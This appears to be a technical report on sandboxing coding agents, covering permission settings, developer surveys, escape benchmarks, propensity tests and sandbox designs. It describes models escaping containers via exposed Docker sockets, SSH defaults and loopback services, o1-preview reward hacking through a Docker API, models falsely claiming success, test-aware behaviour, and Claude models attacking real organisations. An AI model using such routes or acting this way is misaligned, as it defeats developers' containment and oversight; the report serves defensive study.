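Developers who use agents often commit no agent configuration to their projects. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) searched 128,018 GitHub projects for signs of coding agents, including commits that named an agent as co-author. They estimated that 22% to 29% of projects had adopted agents by February 2026, but only 12% contained agent files. A study of committed settings therefore misses many projects that use agents, as well as any settings kept in a developer's home folder.

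Explicit limits on agents seem even rarer. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (Madatha, 2026) examined 6,145 agent configuration files and found that 31, about 0.5%, declared permissions. By comparison, a third of the files for GitHub Actions, which automates builds and tests, declared them.

This contrast is weak evidence that developers are careless. GitHub Actions has a standard way to declare permissions, while agent tools do not, and Madatha describes the program that searched for the declarations as fragile. Madatha also proposes a product for managing agent configuration, and so has an interest in finding that developers manage it badly.

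Madatha reports that 10.1% of tracked files were exact copies of files in other, independent repositories. Copying could spread a permissive setting beyond the project that first needed it. But four-fifths of the files behind the 10.1% figure are GitHub Actions files, so it doesn't measure how often developers copy agent settings.

Agent settings committed to a project apply to everyone who works in it. A repository's settings can let Claude Code run certain commands outside the sandbox, unless an administrator has made the sandbox compulsory, but they can never turn off the sandbox's file limits altogether. In Cursor, a project's settings generally take priority over the developer's own, though not over an administrator's. Developers should therefore read a newly downloaded repository's agent settings before letting an agent work in it.

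### How practitioners answer permission requests

Permission files record what developers allowed but not how they decided. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026. They then turned the recurring answers into a survey, which received 115 usable responses, 107 of which included answers to the questions about permissions.

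Just under half of respondents (47.7%) believed they read permission requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve them by default. One interviewee complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeats the purpose of a faster tool.

A third of respondents said they had become less careful over time. Salerno and colleagues think the true share is probably higher, because people were reporting on their own behavior.

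| Kind of request or setting | Share of the 107 respondents |
|---|---|
| More likely to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| More likely to allow a request in a controlled or isolated environment | 82.2% |
| Less likely to allow file deletion | 69.2% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
| Would never allow root or sudo access | 56.1% |
| Would never allow file deletion | 23.4% |

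The caution about deletion seems to conflict with UpGuard's finding that more than a fifth of settings files allow any deletion. This may be because the two samples contain different people, or because of how Claude Code saves permissions. A developer may approve a harmless deletion several times and then accept a rule that allows all later deletions. Salerno and colleagues advise against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference, since they may reflect fatigue.

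More than half of respondents would refuse root access outright. On Linux, control of Docker Engine amounts to root access, but a developer who relies on this rule may still approve a request to start a test database with Docker because it doesn't look like a request for root. "Read-only" can also mislead, since a process can still send commands to Docker through a socket mounted read-only.

The most important result for sandboxed agents is that 82.2% of respondents are more willing to approve requests in an isolated environment. Three interviewees also said they paid less attention in isolated environments. This makes sense if the sandbox confines the agent. But if the clinic's developer has opened every localhost port on the Mac, the sandbox may encourage the developer to approve requests quickly even though the agent can reach the debugger.

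It is unclear how well developers understand their agents. In the survey, 73.0% of respondents said they fully understood what their agents did, but almost half of the interviewees described partial or no understanding. The researchers recruited people through professional contacts, Reddit and social media, and just over half of the respondents worked in Sweden or Brazil. The percentages therefore give a rough idea of attitudes but are not reliable estimates for all developers.

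Writing rules in advance may not solve approval fatigue. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 people supervised a simulated day of agent actions. Rules that participants wrote themselves blocked less overreach than approving each action or leaving the review to an AI model. A person had explicitly approved most of the actions that overreached.

### Permissions and running services

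Kapner and colleagues distinguish between whether a setting exists in a file, how the harness interprets it, and whether an agent on someone's machine uses it. They measure the first and check the second against documentation, but do not measure the third. UpGuard's counts also come from files alone.

Neither study counted mounted Docker sockets, containers on the host's network, or loopback ports that an agent could reach. The closest figure is UpGuard's 21.3% for curl, which shows that many developers let an agent send requests to any address, but not whether a debugger or another service was listening.

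Researchers could count some of these exposures in public repositories, because Docker Compose and dev container files can record a mounted Docker socket, host networking or a port published on every address. The count would include containers that no agent ever used. It would also miss sockets that developers mounted by hand and most programs that run directly on the host.

The clinic's repository could look the same whether its debugger runs inside the agent's microVM or on the laptop. To measure exposure directly, researchers would have to examine developers' machines while agents are working and record which services are running and which of them each sandbox can reach.

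## What tests show about agents and open services

Researchers test agents for capability, which is whether an agent can use an opening to get out of its sandbox when told to, and propensity, which is whether it does so unasked while working on something else. Even a complete record of the services an agent can reach would not show what it would do with them.

Whether an agent's ability or its willingness to leave the sandbox matters more depends on what has gone wrong. In a successful prompt injection, the attacker supplies the instruction to leave, so the agent's ability is the main limit on the damage. If there is no attacker and the agent is just stuck on the clinic's cancellation page, even a very capable agent does no harm through the debugger unless it decides to use it.

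### How SandboxEscapeBench works

The most detailed capability test is SandboxEscapeBench, from the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?* introduces it as the first benchmark to examine that question systematically.

In *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026) put an agent in a container with a deliberate weakness and told it to escape. The agent knew it was in a container but not what the weakness was. To succeed, it had to read a line of text from a file on the machine outside the container and submit it. This made the scoring unambiguous, which was useful because some models falsely claim success. DeepSeek-R1 did so in 86.7% of its failed runs.

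The container ran inside a virtual machine, so an agent that escaped the container was still inside a second sandbox. This let the researchers test real escapes without risking their own computers.

The benchmark has 18 tasks in three layers. Four concern orchestration, the software that manages groups of containers, and eight concern the container engine and related software, including the settings a container runs with. The other six concern the kernel and the separation it provides. Every weakness belongs to a publicly documented class and has a known solution, so the benchmark doesn't measure whether agents can discover new kinds of flaw. One expert rated each task from 1 to 5 by how long a security professional would need, and two others checked the ratings.

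Each model attempted each task five times. Each attempt could use up to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes.

### Results by difficulty and model

GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5 were the strongest models in the original tests.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Planted weaknesses | Estimated time for a professional | Success of GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | An exposed Docker socket, a container with almost no restrictions, a writable folder of host settings | Under 10 minutes | Nearly every run |
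| 2 | 3 | A Kubernetes account with too many rights, and other excessive privileges | 10 to 30 minutes | Nearly every run |
| 3 | 7 | Known flaws in container software and the kernel, and privileges that are harder to exploit | 30 minutes to 2 hours | 40% of runs |
| 4 | 2 | Two known Kubernetes flaws | 30 minutes to an hour | None |
| 5 | 3 | Two kernel flaws and one in a container engine used with Kubernetes | 1 to 2 hours | None |

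The claim that the models succeeded in nearly every run at the two easiest levels is an inference. Marchand and colleagues describe success at those levels only as high, but GPT-5 succeeded in 50% of all its runs and Opus 4.5 in 49%. With a success rate of 40% at level 3 and no successes above it, the models could reach those averages only by failing very few runs at levels 1 and 2. The level 3 figure is less certain because it rests on about 35 runs per model, with a margin of error from 26% to 56%.

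An exposed container engine was among the easiest ways out in the benchmark, which is unsurprising given how much control the engine gives its callers. Smaller models scored much lower overall (18% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 16% for the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B), but they often did well on the most direct misconfigurations. A developer who has mounted the engine's socket therefore gets little protection from choosing a weaker model.

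One of the level 4 tasks is closer to the setup on the clinic's laptop. It recreates the Kubernetes flaw that let containers reach services on a node's loopback interface, and runs a vulnerable web service there. None of the original models completed it. The task probably makes an open debugger look safer than it is, because the agent had to find both a route to the service and a flaw in it, while an agent that reaches a debugger without a login can use it without finding a flaw.

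Marchand and colleagues also gave GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 a hint naming the weakness. With small token budgets, both models did much better, which suggests that finding the weakness was the hard part early in a run. With larger budgets, the hint still roughly doubled Opus 4.5's success on hard tasks but hardly changed GPT-5's. Across the benchmark, success rose by roughly the same amount each time the budget grew by the same factor, and many runs cost only about a dollar. An agent may therefore find a service in a long session that it would miss in a short one.

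### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, less than five months after releasing Opus 4.5. Mythos Preview succeeded at least once on all 18 tasks in the updated results, including the loopback task.

The improvement was large, but Marchand and colleagues' headline comparison of 100% for Mythos Preview with 56% for Opus 4.5 exaggerates it. The 56% is the share of individual runs that succeeded, while the 100% is the share of tasks on which at least one run succeeded. A model that succeeds in half its attempts at a task has about a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five. The newer models could also use up to 100 million tokens per run, 40 times the original limit. The 56% differs from the 49% in the paper's main results.

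Mythos Preview failed 14 runs, or about one in six if it made all 90 attempts. In all 14, the sandbox stopped responding because the agent had broken it while trying to get out. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5 each failed about a third of their runs, again assuming 90 attempts each, and roughly half to two-thirds of those failures were crashes.

Whether any attempt succeeds is the relevant measure for an attacker who can keep trying. The success rate per run is more useful to a developer assessing the risk of a single session. That developer may at least notice if the sandbox crashes.

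### When a model declines to try

A capability test measures what a model can do only if the model tries. The instructions in SandboxEscapeBench described the agent as a well-intentioned researcher and permitted anything necessary to complete the challenge, but some models still held back.

GPT-5.2 succeeded in 27% of runs, well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that changes in training may have weakened its skills as an agent. Another possible explanation, based on their transcripts, is that GPT-5.2 refused some tasks and stopped early on others. It refused four of the 18 tasks at the outset, and about 46% of its runs contained language resembling a refusal later on. In 92.3% of its failures, it stopped before its budget ran out, which Opus 4.5 never did.

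The model used some of that language in runs where it carried on and succeeded, so refusals may not explain the whole gap. Still, GPT-5.2's score is better treated as a minimum for what it could do. If a prompt injection disguised the escape as ordinary work, the model might not hold back in the same way.

### A login service that nobody meant to test

While developing the benchmark, the researchers found four unintended escape routes. Two relied on kernel flaws that the researchers were not testing. In the other two, the agent got out through the SSH service on the virtual machine running the container.

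The container could reach this service over the network, and the service still accepted the virtual machine software's default credentials. The service was unrelated to the task, but it met all four conditions for a way out. Marchand and colleagues turned off password logins and replaced the default key.

These two escapes are more informative about ordinary development machines than many of the planned tasks, because they involved a service that people had set up for their own convenience and then overlooked. Those people were specialists building a test of sandbox escape. The escapes do not show that an agent would try to get out unprompted, since this one had been told to and found an easier way.

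UK AISI researchers deployed a different agent, OpenClaw, on their research platform and blocked its access to outside networks except through internal proxies to language models. They asked it only to learn as much as it could about its deployment. It identified the organisation, inferred its operator's full name, mapped part of the cloud infrastructure and reconstructed a timeline of the institute's research. It did not need to break out of the sandbox to do this. An agent can use stray information inside a sandbox to learn which services and accounts exist around it, which is much of the work of finding a way out.

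### The Docker case from 2024

The best-known early case of an agent using an exposed container engine appears in OpenAI's (2024) September system card, a safety report on its first o1 models. The test was meant to check whether a version of o1-preview without its final safety measures could exploit a flaw in software running in a separate container, but a fault in the test system kept that container from starting.

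While looking for the cause, the model found that it could access the Docker API on the machine running the test because of a misconfiguration. According to Marchand and colleagues' summary, it used the API to create containers and read protected files. OpenAI classed this as reward hacking, in which a model reaches the measured goal in a way its developers did not intend.

Nobody had told the model to take over the engine, so the case is evidence of propensity. But the model was doing a hacking exercise, in which looking around the network is normal, and the task was impossible as set. A coding agent whose tests cannot reach their database is similarly stuck, though it has less reason to treat every open port as part of its task. OpenAI's agents in 2026 also turned to the package mirror when they lacked something they needed.

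A single case doesn't show how often this happens. OpenAI (2024) reported no such reward hacking on its cybersecurity tasks in its December system card for the finished o1. That was encouraging at the time, but both models are now more than two years old.

### Anthropic's weakened sandboxes

Measuring an agent's tendency to leave its sandbox requires many ordinary tasks in which leaving is possible and useful but not requested. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes Siren, a test built this way at Anthropic. Siren gives a model a routine task in a deliberately weakened sandbox and places something outside it that would help with the task. The test has 26 environments, made from Docker containers, Linux namespaces and virtual machines, according to *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026).

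Siren distinguishes whether a model reached outside its sandbox from whether it then behaved in a misaligned way. The term "escape" usually covers both. Faisal reports that newer Claude models reached outside at rates of 21–32% and misused what they found at rates of 0.6–1.6%. O'Rahilly and Kaviani report that misaligned behaviour was far more common in earlier models.

The distinction makes sense for judging a model's character but is less reassuring for a developer. An agent that connects to the clinic's debugger only to learn why a cancellation fails may mean no harm, but it has still run code with the developer's permissions, and a mistake could damage files that the sandbox was supposed to protect.

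Anthropic had published other figures two weeks earlier, when it released Claude Mythos 5.2. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports how often models in a deliberately weakened sandbox used files or credentials from outside it.

| Model | Scenarios in which it used outside files or credentials |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
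| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

The gap between the two newer models is too small to mean much. The large fall from 39% shows that propensity can drop steeply while models become more capable. Anthropic treats the result as a matter of alignment. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the system card, lists sandbox escapes in the alignment chapter, not with the tests of hacking skill.

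The 3.1% is not directly comparable with Siren's 21–32%. Using an outside credential is narrower than reaching outside the sandbox, but broader than using that credential in a misaligned way. The three sets of figures are in the expected order, but the scenarios behind them may differ.

These rates are also per tempting scenario, not per task. Suppose one in a hundred tasks on the clinic's laptop offered the agent a useful opening of this kind. At 3.1%, the agent would then use outside files or credentials in about three of every ten thousand tasks. The one in a hundred is invented, and nobody has measured the real figure. The real figure would depend heavily on the developer's settings, and would be far higher on a Mac with every localhost port open than on one with the default sandbox.

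A model's surroundings also affect how likely it is to reach outside its sandbox. O'Rahilly and Kaviani found that simple measures at deployment, such as describing the sandbox and its rules to the model and giving it tools to report weaknesses in the sandbox, reduced this behavior by up to 96%. They also used Siren to tune auto mode, which many Anthropic products use to check an agent's actions before they run.

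If much of the effect comes from explaining the rules, some of these models may have crossed the boundary because they did not know where it was. A developer could help prevent this by explaining the boundary in a few lines of the project's instructions. That explanation would not help against prompt injection, where an attacker supplies instructions too.

All these rates come from Anthropic and concern Claude, so they are a poor basis for predicting how GPT-6.2 Astra or an open-weight model would behave in the same sandbox.

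### Agents under orders to attack

Some real incidents fall between the two categories. After OpenAI disclosed its agents' break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, Anthropic searched its own records. Its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* describes three cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) adds a fourth and reports that a search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

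In all four cases, the test's instructions said that the model was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. The models had orders to attack, so this is partly evidence of capability, but those orders did not include attacking those organisations.

Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That view is reasonable, and in some cases the models even tried to stop the task. But the models' belief that they were in a simulation does not fully explain what happened. When Anthropic changed one transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm and attacked anyway.

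Anthropic reported that in September 2026 an outside tester saw Claude Mythos 5.1 exploit a flaw in its sandbox to read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident as low severity. This one case confirms that such escapes occur in tests that Anthropic's staff didn't design, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

### Models that suspect a test

An opening planted for a test can look artificial, and a model that detects the test may act differently than it would on a developer's laptop.

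In the LessWrong post *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) examines the Mythos 5.2 system card's findings on evaluation awareness. In Anthropic's automated behavioural audit, investigators with access to the model's internal activity looked for signs that it treated the situation as a test and let that shape a substantive choice. A judge model found good evidence of this in 43% of Mythos 5.2's transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5.

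Those percentages come from a broad audit, not the sandbox test, so they don't mean that 43% of the sandbox results are wrong. cheema complains that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much the awareness changes the model's behaviour, or in which direction. The 3.1% figure could be too low if the model stayed inside the sandbox because it thought someone was watching, or too high if it took more liberties because it thought nothing was real.

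SandboxEscapeBench avoids this problem by telling the agent that it is playing an escape game. However, the researchers planted a weakness in every task, and nothing monitored the agent or tried to stop it, so Marchand and colleagues caution against reading the success rates as the likelihood of a compromise in a defended system. But their agents were fairly simple, with no web search or lasting memory, and better-equipped ones might do more. Few developers monitor connections between programs on their own machines, so in that respect a developer's laptop is usually closer to the benchmark than to a defended system.

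### Services that remain untested

SandboxEscapeBench does not cover most services on a developer's machine. The table below shows what the benchmark and the individual cases cover. The table leaves out Siren because its overall rates combine 26 environments and don't separate out individual services.

| Service | Agent told to get out | Agent given another goal |
|---|---|---|
| Docker Engine | One of the easiest tasks | The o1-preview case |
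| Kubernetes' control interface | A level 2 task | No test |
| Web service on the host's loopback | A level 4 task with a planted flaw | No test |
| SSH login on the host | Two unplanned escapes | No test |
| Package mirror | No test | The OpenAI incident |
| Development server | No test | No test |
| Debugging endpoint | No test | No test |
| Database | No test | No test |
| Browser with the developer's logins | No test | No test |
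| Harness's own control interface | No test | No test |

The empty rows include the debugger, the main danger on the clinic's laptop. People have shown that several of these services will carry out harmful requests. For example, OX Security used DeepSeek Harness's control interface to remove a session's confinement. This shows what the service permits, but not whether an agent would find the interface and choose to use it.

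The missing tests might add little to what is known about agents' capability. An agent that can use a Docker socket in nearly every run can presumably use a debugger with no login, because both execute the commands they receive. It is much harder to infer how likely agents are to use these services to leave their sandboxes. A coding agent has good reasons to connect to a debugger or a database during normal work, so it may not recognize the connection as leaving its sandbox, and a researcher would have to decide which uses count as an escape.

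SandboxEscapeBench openly instructs agents to escape, and Siren relies on temptation. Neither tests prompt injection, so they don't measure how often a hidden instruction in a project file would lead an agent to use a local service it would otherwise have left alone.

The choice of sandbox also matters. SandboxEscapeBench covers Docker containers and Kubernetes pods, and Siren adds Linux namespaces and virtual machines. Neither covers Seatbelt, which confines the agent on the clinic's Mac.

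## Sandbox designs that keep the services inside

Tests have covered few of the services on the clinic's laptop, so the developer has no good reason to assume that an agent would leave them alone. Blocking every service is safe, but then the agent can't use its database or debugger. The developer can instead run the services inside the sandbox with the agent, as in the earlier example where the clinic's development server and debugger ran inside the agent's microVM.

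In terms of the four conditions, blocking a port removes reach. Moving the service inside removes authority and lets the agent go on working.

### Four designs compared

| | OS-level sandbox with its own network | Container on a restricted network | MicroVM with its own engine | Remote sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loopback | Its own | Its own | Its own, plus any host port the developer allows | The remote machine's |
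| Container engine | None inside, and the host's socket needs a separate block | None inside, if nobody mounts the host's socket | A private one | Depends on the provider, but not the laptop's |
| Forwarded ports | The developer needs a relay to see the page | The developer may need a relay container | One forward into the microVM | A forward or a web address from the provider |
| Database | An ordinary process inside | A neighbouring container | A container on the private engine | A remote copy, or the laptop's through a tunnel |
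| Credentials | Host files stay readable unless a rule hides them | Only those the developer passes in | A proxy on the host can add them to requests | Those passed in, and possibly the account that runs the sandbox |
| Condition removed | Reach to ports, but not always to sockets | Reach | Reach to the host's services, and authority for those inside | Reach to the laptop, and authority over it for services on the remote machine |

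The OS-level sandbox is the lightest of these designs. On Linux, the agent can start PostgreSQL inside it as an ordinary process and connect over the sandbox's own loopback. The harness still needs a separate rule to block the Docker socket. On macOS, Seatbelt cannot give the sandbox its own loopback.

The agent's container and a database container can share a private network without publishing any ports on the laptop. If that network uses Docker's isolated mode, the developer's browser can't directly reach the cancellation page, and the agent can't directly reach a package registry. A proxy container connected to both sides can restore those routes, but it then has wider access than its callers and needs the same scrutiny as OpenAI's package mirror. On Docker Desktop, the developer should also test whether the agent's container can still reach the host through `host.docker.internal`.

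Of the three local designs, only the microVM lets the agent build images and start containers without touching the host's engine.

A remote sandbox runs the agent's commands on another machine, usually a cloud provider's. The agent cannot reach anything on the developer's laptop unless the developer opens a tunnel back to it, for instance to use a local database. But the remote machine has its own network neighbours, and attackers may target the account that launches the sandboxes. Daytona (2026), a company that provides remote sandboxes, disclosed in April that this account's credential could end up inside the sandbox. Anyone who stole it would have had all of the account's permissions, including access to the organization's other sandboxes, and their activity would have looked ordinary in the audit log. Daytona deployed a fix within five hours of the report. Its proxy now removes the credential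 before a request reaches the sandbox.

This comparison is based on how the designs work, because there is little experimental evidence for ranking them. In a survey, Rashidi found that researchers test isolation designs and permission systems against attackers but almost never compare them on a shared benchmark.

### A working session in Docker Sandboxes

Docker Sandboxes follows the microVM design, and its documentation is detailed enough to trace the clinic's agent through a session.

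The developer first chooses what source code the sandbox can access. In clone mode, Docker gives the microVM a read-only view of the repository, and the agent works on a private copy. The agent can act as root inside the microVM because Docker doesn't rely on permissions there for isolation. It relies on the hypervisor, the program that runs virtual machines and keeps them apart.

When the agent starts the clinic's containers, its commands go to an engine inside the microVM. Like the host's engine, this one will share its whole file system with any container on request, but that file system is the microVM's. The 2025 flaw in Docker Desktop, which let a container control the engine without a mounted socket, would have been far less serious with a private engine like this.

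When the agent next installs a package, the download, like all outgoing TCP traffic, passes through a proxy on the host, which allows a connection only if a rule matches its destination. The sandbox's name server applies the same policy to lookups. UDP is off by default, and Docker blocks ICMP, the protocol that the ping command uses.

The harness also has to contact its model, which requires an API key, a secret that identifies the paying account. As with Claude Code's masking option, the proxy on the host adds the key to the outgoing request, so code in the sandbox never has access to it.

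To see the cancellation page, the developer publishes port 3000 from the sandbox. When the work is done, the developer fetches the agent's commits and reviews them before merging. According to Docker's documentation from early November 2026, fetching used to create its own loopback service, a Git server on the host's localhost that served the private copy. By December, Docker had replaced that server by default with a socket that only the developer's account can use. Deleting the sandbox deletes the microVM and everything in it, including the test database.

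### The openings that remain

Even a microVM has openings, because the agent still needs source code, packages and a model. Docker's documentation lists these openings and several more. Some depend on the developer's choices, while others, such as SSH agent forwarding, are on by default.

| Opening | What it allows | How to narrow it |
|---|---|---|
| Directly shared folder | The agent can change files that the developer's tools later run. A hard link, a second name for the same file, can expose a file from outside the folder | Clone mode, or no host folder |
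| Read-only source in clone mode | The agent can read every file in the repository folder, including `.env` files that Git ignores | Keep secrets elsewhere |
| Shared skills folder | An agent with write access can change instructions that an agent in another sandbox later follows | Opt out for each sandbox |
| SSH agent | Any process in the sandbox can have the developer's keys sign a request | Turn forwarding off |
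| Local MCP servers | The agent can use tools that run on the host, outside the microVM | Register only trusted servers |
| Environment files | These can list commands that run on the host with the developer's rights | Read the plan that Docker shows before approving it |
| Clipboard | The agent can place text where the developer may paste it | Check the text before pasting |
| Default list of sites | Broad entries, such as all of Google's API addresses, cover many unrelated services | Remove unneeded entries |

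Docker's security overview describes the skills folder as read-only by default in one place and writable by default in another, so the folder's actual setting is worth checking. If it is writable, all the sandboxes that use it effectively share one boundary.

The University of Cambridge is trying out Docker Sandboxes. Its teams start from the Balanced preset and record the extra sites each project allows in a file beside the code. A colleague then sees every addition in review, whereas a rule added on one laptop is easily forgotten.

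### Flaws in the openings

Each opening depends on software outside the microVM that handles the agent's requests, and most of the published flaws have been in this software. stack.watch's vulnerability list, *Docker Sandboxes*, has 12 entries between June and mid-November 2026. Eleven concern files, connections or credentials that cross the boundary, and the twelfth involves other users of the same computer. None describes an agent defeating the separate kernel or the processor's virtualization.

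| What crosses the boundary | Flaws | A mistaken assumption behind one of them |
|---|---|---|
| Shared or copied files | 5 | A stored path still leads to the same file |
| Network traffic | 2 | Limits on web traffic also cover name lookups |
| Credentials | 2 | Hostnames with different capital letters are different hosts |
| Local sockets | 1 | A socket's path cannot change between the check and the connection |
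| Published ports | 1 | Removing a published port also cancels the request to publish it |

The most severe flaw, rated 9.4 out of 10, was in file sharing on macOS. It could let a malicious sandbox read and change any host file available to the program that ran the microVM. The second most severe, rated 8.7, was in the relay that connects the microVM to sockets in the shared folder. It could connect the sandbox to a socket outside that folder and give an agent access to whatever service was listening there, including a bridging service that the developer had deliberately left outside the sandbox.

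Docker fixed both in version 0.42.0 on 7 September. Security NEXT's *隔離実行環境「Docker Sandboxes」に複数脆弱性* (2026), a Japanese news report, says Docker advised anyone who could not update to use clone mode and add no writable host folders.

Twelve flaws in six months show where to look for weaknesses, but not that Docker's product is worse than its rivals, since a company that looks for flaws and publishes them will have a longer list. Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, quotes a similar conclusion from the security company Trail of Bits, based on the success of the model GPT 5.6-Cyber. Trail of Bits warns that an off-the-shelf virtual machine exposes too much software to contain an agent skilled at hacking, and that even a display adds to the exposure. The clinic's agent is building a web page, so it is much less likely to attack the microVM. But if a prompt injection took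 over a capable model, the developer would want as few exposed features as possible.

### An API key sent to the wrong place

At the end of November, Docker disclosed another serious flaw, CVE-2026-136998, in the proxy that supplies API keys. The flaw involved kits, which are packaged agent configurations. A kit can specify which service's key it needs and where the proxy should send it, and Docker asks the developer to approve this.

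According to Intruder's *CVE-2026-136998* (2026), which reproduces Docker's record, the software stored the approved destinations but did not enforce them when the proxy inserted a key for a third-party kit. A malicious kit could reuse an approved service with a different destination, and the proxy would send the developer's real key there. The attack worked only if the developer had already approved the service and then launched the malicious kit. Docker rated the flaw medium, at 5.6 out of 10.

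In Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998*, Peyton Kennedy, who discovered the flaw, describes a kit that is legitimately approved once and turns malicious in a later update. SC Media's *Docker sandboxes vulnerability exposes developer API keys* (2026) reports that the flaw affected 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub, and that the logs did not record when the proxy had inserted a key. Version 0.55.0 fixed the flaw on 30 November. SC Media advises developers to update, review earlier approvals and replace their keys if they see anything suspicious. Given the gap in the logs, the service's own record of key use is probably a better place to look for misuse.

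The proxy was a confused deputy. It could read keys the kit could not, accepted the kit's instructions because of an old approval, and let the kit choose where the key went. The microVM worked correctly throughout, the key never entered it, and the agent did not have to misbehave.

The flaw had appeared in version 0.43.0, which Docker released on 15 September, eight days after it fixed the file sharing and the socket relay. Developers who kept their sandboxes up to date were exposed for about eleven weeks.

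In its advice on agent sandboxes, the chipmaker NVIDIA recommends both keeping secrets out of the sandbox in this way and asking the user each time an action would break isolation. "Allow-once / run-many is not an adequate control," it warns. A fresh prompt would have given the developer a chance to notice the new destination, but people pay less attention to prompts they see often, and many would probably have approved this one. Tying the approval to the destination is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the user's attention.

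### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on autonomous agents on 20 August 2026 and is preparing formal guidance to replace it. The advice is mainly for organizations that give agents considerable freedom, but much of it also applies to an agent running on a laptop.

Turner, in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*, reports that the NCSC wants agents always to work in a sandbox. The NCSC's scale for compute isolation runs from an agent that shares a machine with other work, without any isolation, to one on dedicated hardware. Turner does not name hypervisors, but a microVM would presumably rank above a container because it has its own kernel, and below dedicated hardware because it shares the laptop's processor and memory.

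The NCSC also warns that agents may find weaknesses in the controls around them, so it recommends several layers of isolation and regular checks that each one still works. For especially risky work, it prefers a disconnected environment with tools and information downloaded in advance. *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* (Mascellino, 2026) adds that the agent, its supporting services and the model should run separately where possible. This advice is compatible with keeping services inside the sandbox. The clinic's test database can sit beside the agent because it holds nothing of value, while a package mirror or a proxy with real keys should have its own boundary.

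The advice has a second scale for network access, which Heaton (2026), in *NCSC has written the rules for AI that acts on its own*, sets out:

| Level | What the agent can contact |
|---|---|
| 1 | The whole internet |
| 2 | An approved list of destinations |
| 3 | Only the model's own service |
| 4 | Nothing outside, with the model running inside the sandbox |

A microVM with open internet access would do well on the first scale and badly on the second. Docker's Balanced preset corresponds to level 2. Once the clinic's packages are installed and its database is running inside the sandbox, the agent could do most of its work at level 3.

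The NCSC tells organizations to consider the services an agent can access indirectly as well as directly, which is the same idea as total reach. It includes API keys, SSH keys and logged-in sessions when assessing the damage an agent could do. It recommends proxies that add credentials to requests, as Docker's does. That advice still holds despite CVE-2026-136998, because the alternative is usually to put the key in the sandbox, where any malicious package could read it.

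### What the stronger designs cost

Full virtualization often slows an agent's work only slightly. *Securing Agentic Workflows*, Dartmouth College's advice to its developers, says the overhead is usually modest compared with that of calling the model. Large builds and long test suites may slow down more, because they use the processor and disk heavily and seldom wait for the model.

Memory and disk space matter more. Each microVM runs its own kernel and engine and cannot use the container images already on the host. A developer with agents working on three tasks in separate microVMs needs three copies of the clinic's database and its images, which may limit how many agents can work at once on a small laptop.

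When the developer changes the structure of the appointments table, every copy needs the same change, or the agents will test their code against an old version. A script that builds the database and fills it with invented patients solves most of this problem. If an agent drops every table, it destroys only its own copy, which the script can rebuild. Copying the clinic's real records into each sandbox would make mistakes more serious and leave patients' details in several places.

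Research may reduce some of this overhead. Rashidi's survey describes DeltaBox, which saves and restores an agent's environment in a few milliseconds by recording only what has changed.

The inconvenience of these designs may be their most important drawback for security, because it tempts the developer to open more routes to the host. For example, the developer's query tool no longer finds the database at its usual address, the editor's debugger needs a forwarded port, and the agent's browser is not signed in to the staff dashboard. A microVM with five such routes could easily be less safe than a simpler sandbox with none.

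### When a lighter sandbox is enough

If the developer only wants the agent to reword the cancellation page, the task needs no database, container engine or new packages. An OS-level sandbox with the network off and local sockets blocked starts almost immediately and gives the agent no direct connection to any service on the laptop. For local services, this is safer than a microVM that the developer has allowed to reach port 9229 on the host so that the agent can use the debugger there.

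Organizations choose different levels of isolation. *Agentic Coding*, the developer rules of the courts service of England and Wales (HMCTS), requires developers to use a dev container to keep an agent away from other workspaces. Anthropic uses a different containment design for each of its three main agent products because their audiences differ. The NCSC advises organizations to decide how much freedom an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls.

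A task's size is a poor guide to its risk, however. Correcting one spelling mistake in a newly downloaded repository still exposes the agent to a stranger's text. A lighter sandbox is reasonable when the material is familiar, the agent can read no valuable secrets and the work needs no outside services. If the agent has to start containers or run unfamiliar code, a microVM is worth the overhead. A remote sandbox makes more sense when the developer cannot remove the laptop's access to live systems, provided the remote account does not have the same access.

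When OpenAI moved to microVMs, it also removed the package mirror. The clinic could do the equivalent by moving the debugger and the database into the microVM and then removing the rules that let the agent reach the copies on the host.

### Checks on a developer's own machine

A developer can find most of these problems without special tools. The checks below start with the sandbox, then cover the services that could do the most damage.

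1. Confirm that the sandbox is on. List what runs outside it, including the harness's own tools, local MCP servers and any commands that saved approvals exempt.
2. List the programs listening on the host's ports and local sockets. Look first for a container engine, a debugger and the harness's control interface.
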